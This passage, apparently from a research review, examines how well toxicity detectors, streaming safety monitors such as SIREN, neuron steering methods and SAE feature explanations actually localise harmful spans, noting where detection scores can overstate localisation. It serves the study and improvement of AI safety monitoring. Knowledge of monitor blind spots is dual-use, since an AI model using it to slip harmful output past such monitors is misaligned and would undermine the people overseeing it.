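Toxic Spans also shows that a high detection score doesn't guarantee good localisation. Pavlopoulos and colleagues trained two classifiers on whole-post labels and used the models' attention weights to mark toxic words. BERT separated toxic from harmless posts with an AUROC of 96.1%, compared with 90.9% for a BiLSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text in both directions. But BERT was worse at marking the toxic words, with an F1 of 49.1% against the BiLSTM's 57.7%.

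Attention weights may be a poorer guide to BERT's decisions than to the BiLSTM's, so the comparison doesn't fully test what each model had learned. Within one method, detection and localisation did improve together. With 80,000 more training posts, the BiLSTM's detection AUROC rose to 94.2% and its span F1 to 58.8%, almost the same as a BiLSTM trained on the spans themselves.

Like a global AUROC, a span F1 can combine detection and localisation without showing how much each contributes. On a post without spans, the competition gave a system full marks if it marked nothing and zero if it marked anything. The system of Salemi and colleagues used attention to mark words only after classifying the whole text as hateful. Its F1 rose from 0.609 to 0.808 when they supplied the correct whole-text labels, so many of its errors came from misclassifying whole texts.

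Attention also concentrated on single words. The system found 78% of one-word spans but only 16% of longer spans in full. An SAE feature that is active only on "house" has the same fault, and the share of its activation inside the span would not reveal it.

### Scores at the end of a span

Several recent works use marked spans or token-level scores without measuring localisation. SIREN, the detector in *LLM Safety From Within*, scores a text as a model writes it. At each token, it averages the hidden states from the beginning of the text up to that point and classifies the average. Its score therefore reflects all the text so far rather than the current token alone. After 100 harmless tokens, four harmful ones make up less than 4% of the average, and they continue to affect the scores at later, harmless tokens.

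The researchers tested SIREN on reasoning traces in which people had marked the unsafe span. They measured detection at the end of the span and at points up to 256 tokens later, and SIREN detected more harmful examples than Qwen3Guard-Stream at every point. This is useful evidence about delay, but a detector that flagged every text at its first token would also detect every harmful example by the end of its span. Ruling this out requires scores from before the span. The researchers show these for one example, where the score stays low during harmless deliberation and rises when the content becomes dangerous.

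### Spans marked by a language model

Human marks are expensive, and in *CANS*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) had a language model mark the toxic words instead. They used the marks to decide how strongly to amplify or weaken each neuron in a model. For each neuron, they calculated how a small change in its strength would affect the probability of the marked words, and balanced this against how much the change would disrupt ordinary text. In Qwen3-4B, the share of prompts that led to toxic output fell from 19.17% to 1.00%, and the average score on three general benchmarks did not fall.

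The marks were evidently good enough to guide steering. They don't show where the neurons were active, because the calculation adds up a neuron's effects over every position that influences the marked words. A neuron active only on the prompt could therefore receive a large adjustment. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on the quality of the marks, and that a single span may not capture a complex behaviour.

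A language model could also mark spans for a localisation test, if researchers checked a sample of its marks against human ones. They would especially need to check harmless uses of alarming words and harmful passages that contain no such words. If the model marked spans by vocabulary, keyword features would score very well, and marking more text would make those scores look more certain without correcting them.

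### Segments instead of tokens

Judging longer pieces of text also saves effort. In *Safe-SAIL*, Weng and colleagues scored explanations with a language model. Having it predict an activation for every token produced long, costly answers, so they split each text into eight segments and asked only whether the feature was active in each. Across 1,058 safety features, the segment scores had a correlation of 0.8 with the token-level scores and cost about 55% less.

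A feature for "tell me how to" would score highly if its explanation were accurate, so these scores are not evidence of grounding. Annotators could still use the same shortcut and mark harmful segments, which would avoid arguments about single words and characters.

Segments are less precise than tokens. If a 200-token request is split into eight equal segments, each has 25 tokens, so "Tell me how to" and "break into her house" could easily fall in the same one. Features A and B would then have identical scores. Weng and colleagues suggest combining the two levels where fine detail matters. For a grounding test, that could mean marking segments first and then individual tokens inside the harmful ones.

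The table compares the kinds of evidence in these works and in two from earlier sections.

| Work | What the researchers measured | Localisation number |
|---|---|---|
| Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues | Gate values on tokens against human marks | AUROC and average precision |
| Mallagundla and Patel | Predicted topics of tokens against a language model's marks | F1 and overlap, for business topics only |
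| Fang and colleagues | Positions of alarms and marked onsets in 300 answers | None; maps of chosen examples |
| *LLM Safety From Within* | Harmful texts caught by the end of the marked span or later | None; one example picture |
| Wu and colleagues | Behaviour after steering based on marked spans | None |
| Weng and colleagues | How well explanations predict activations | None; pictures of features on example requests |
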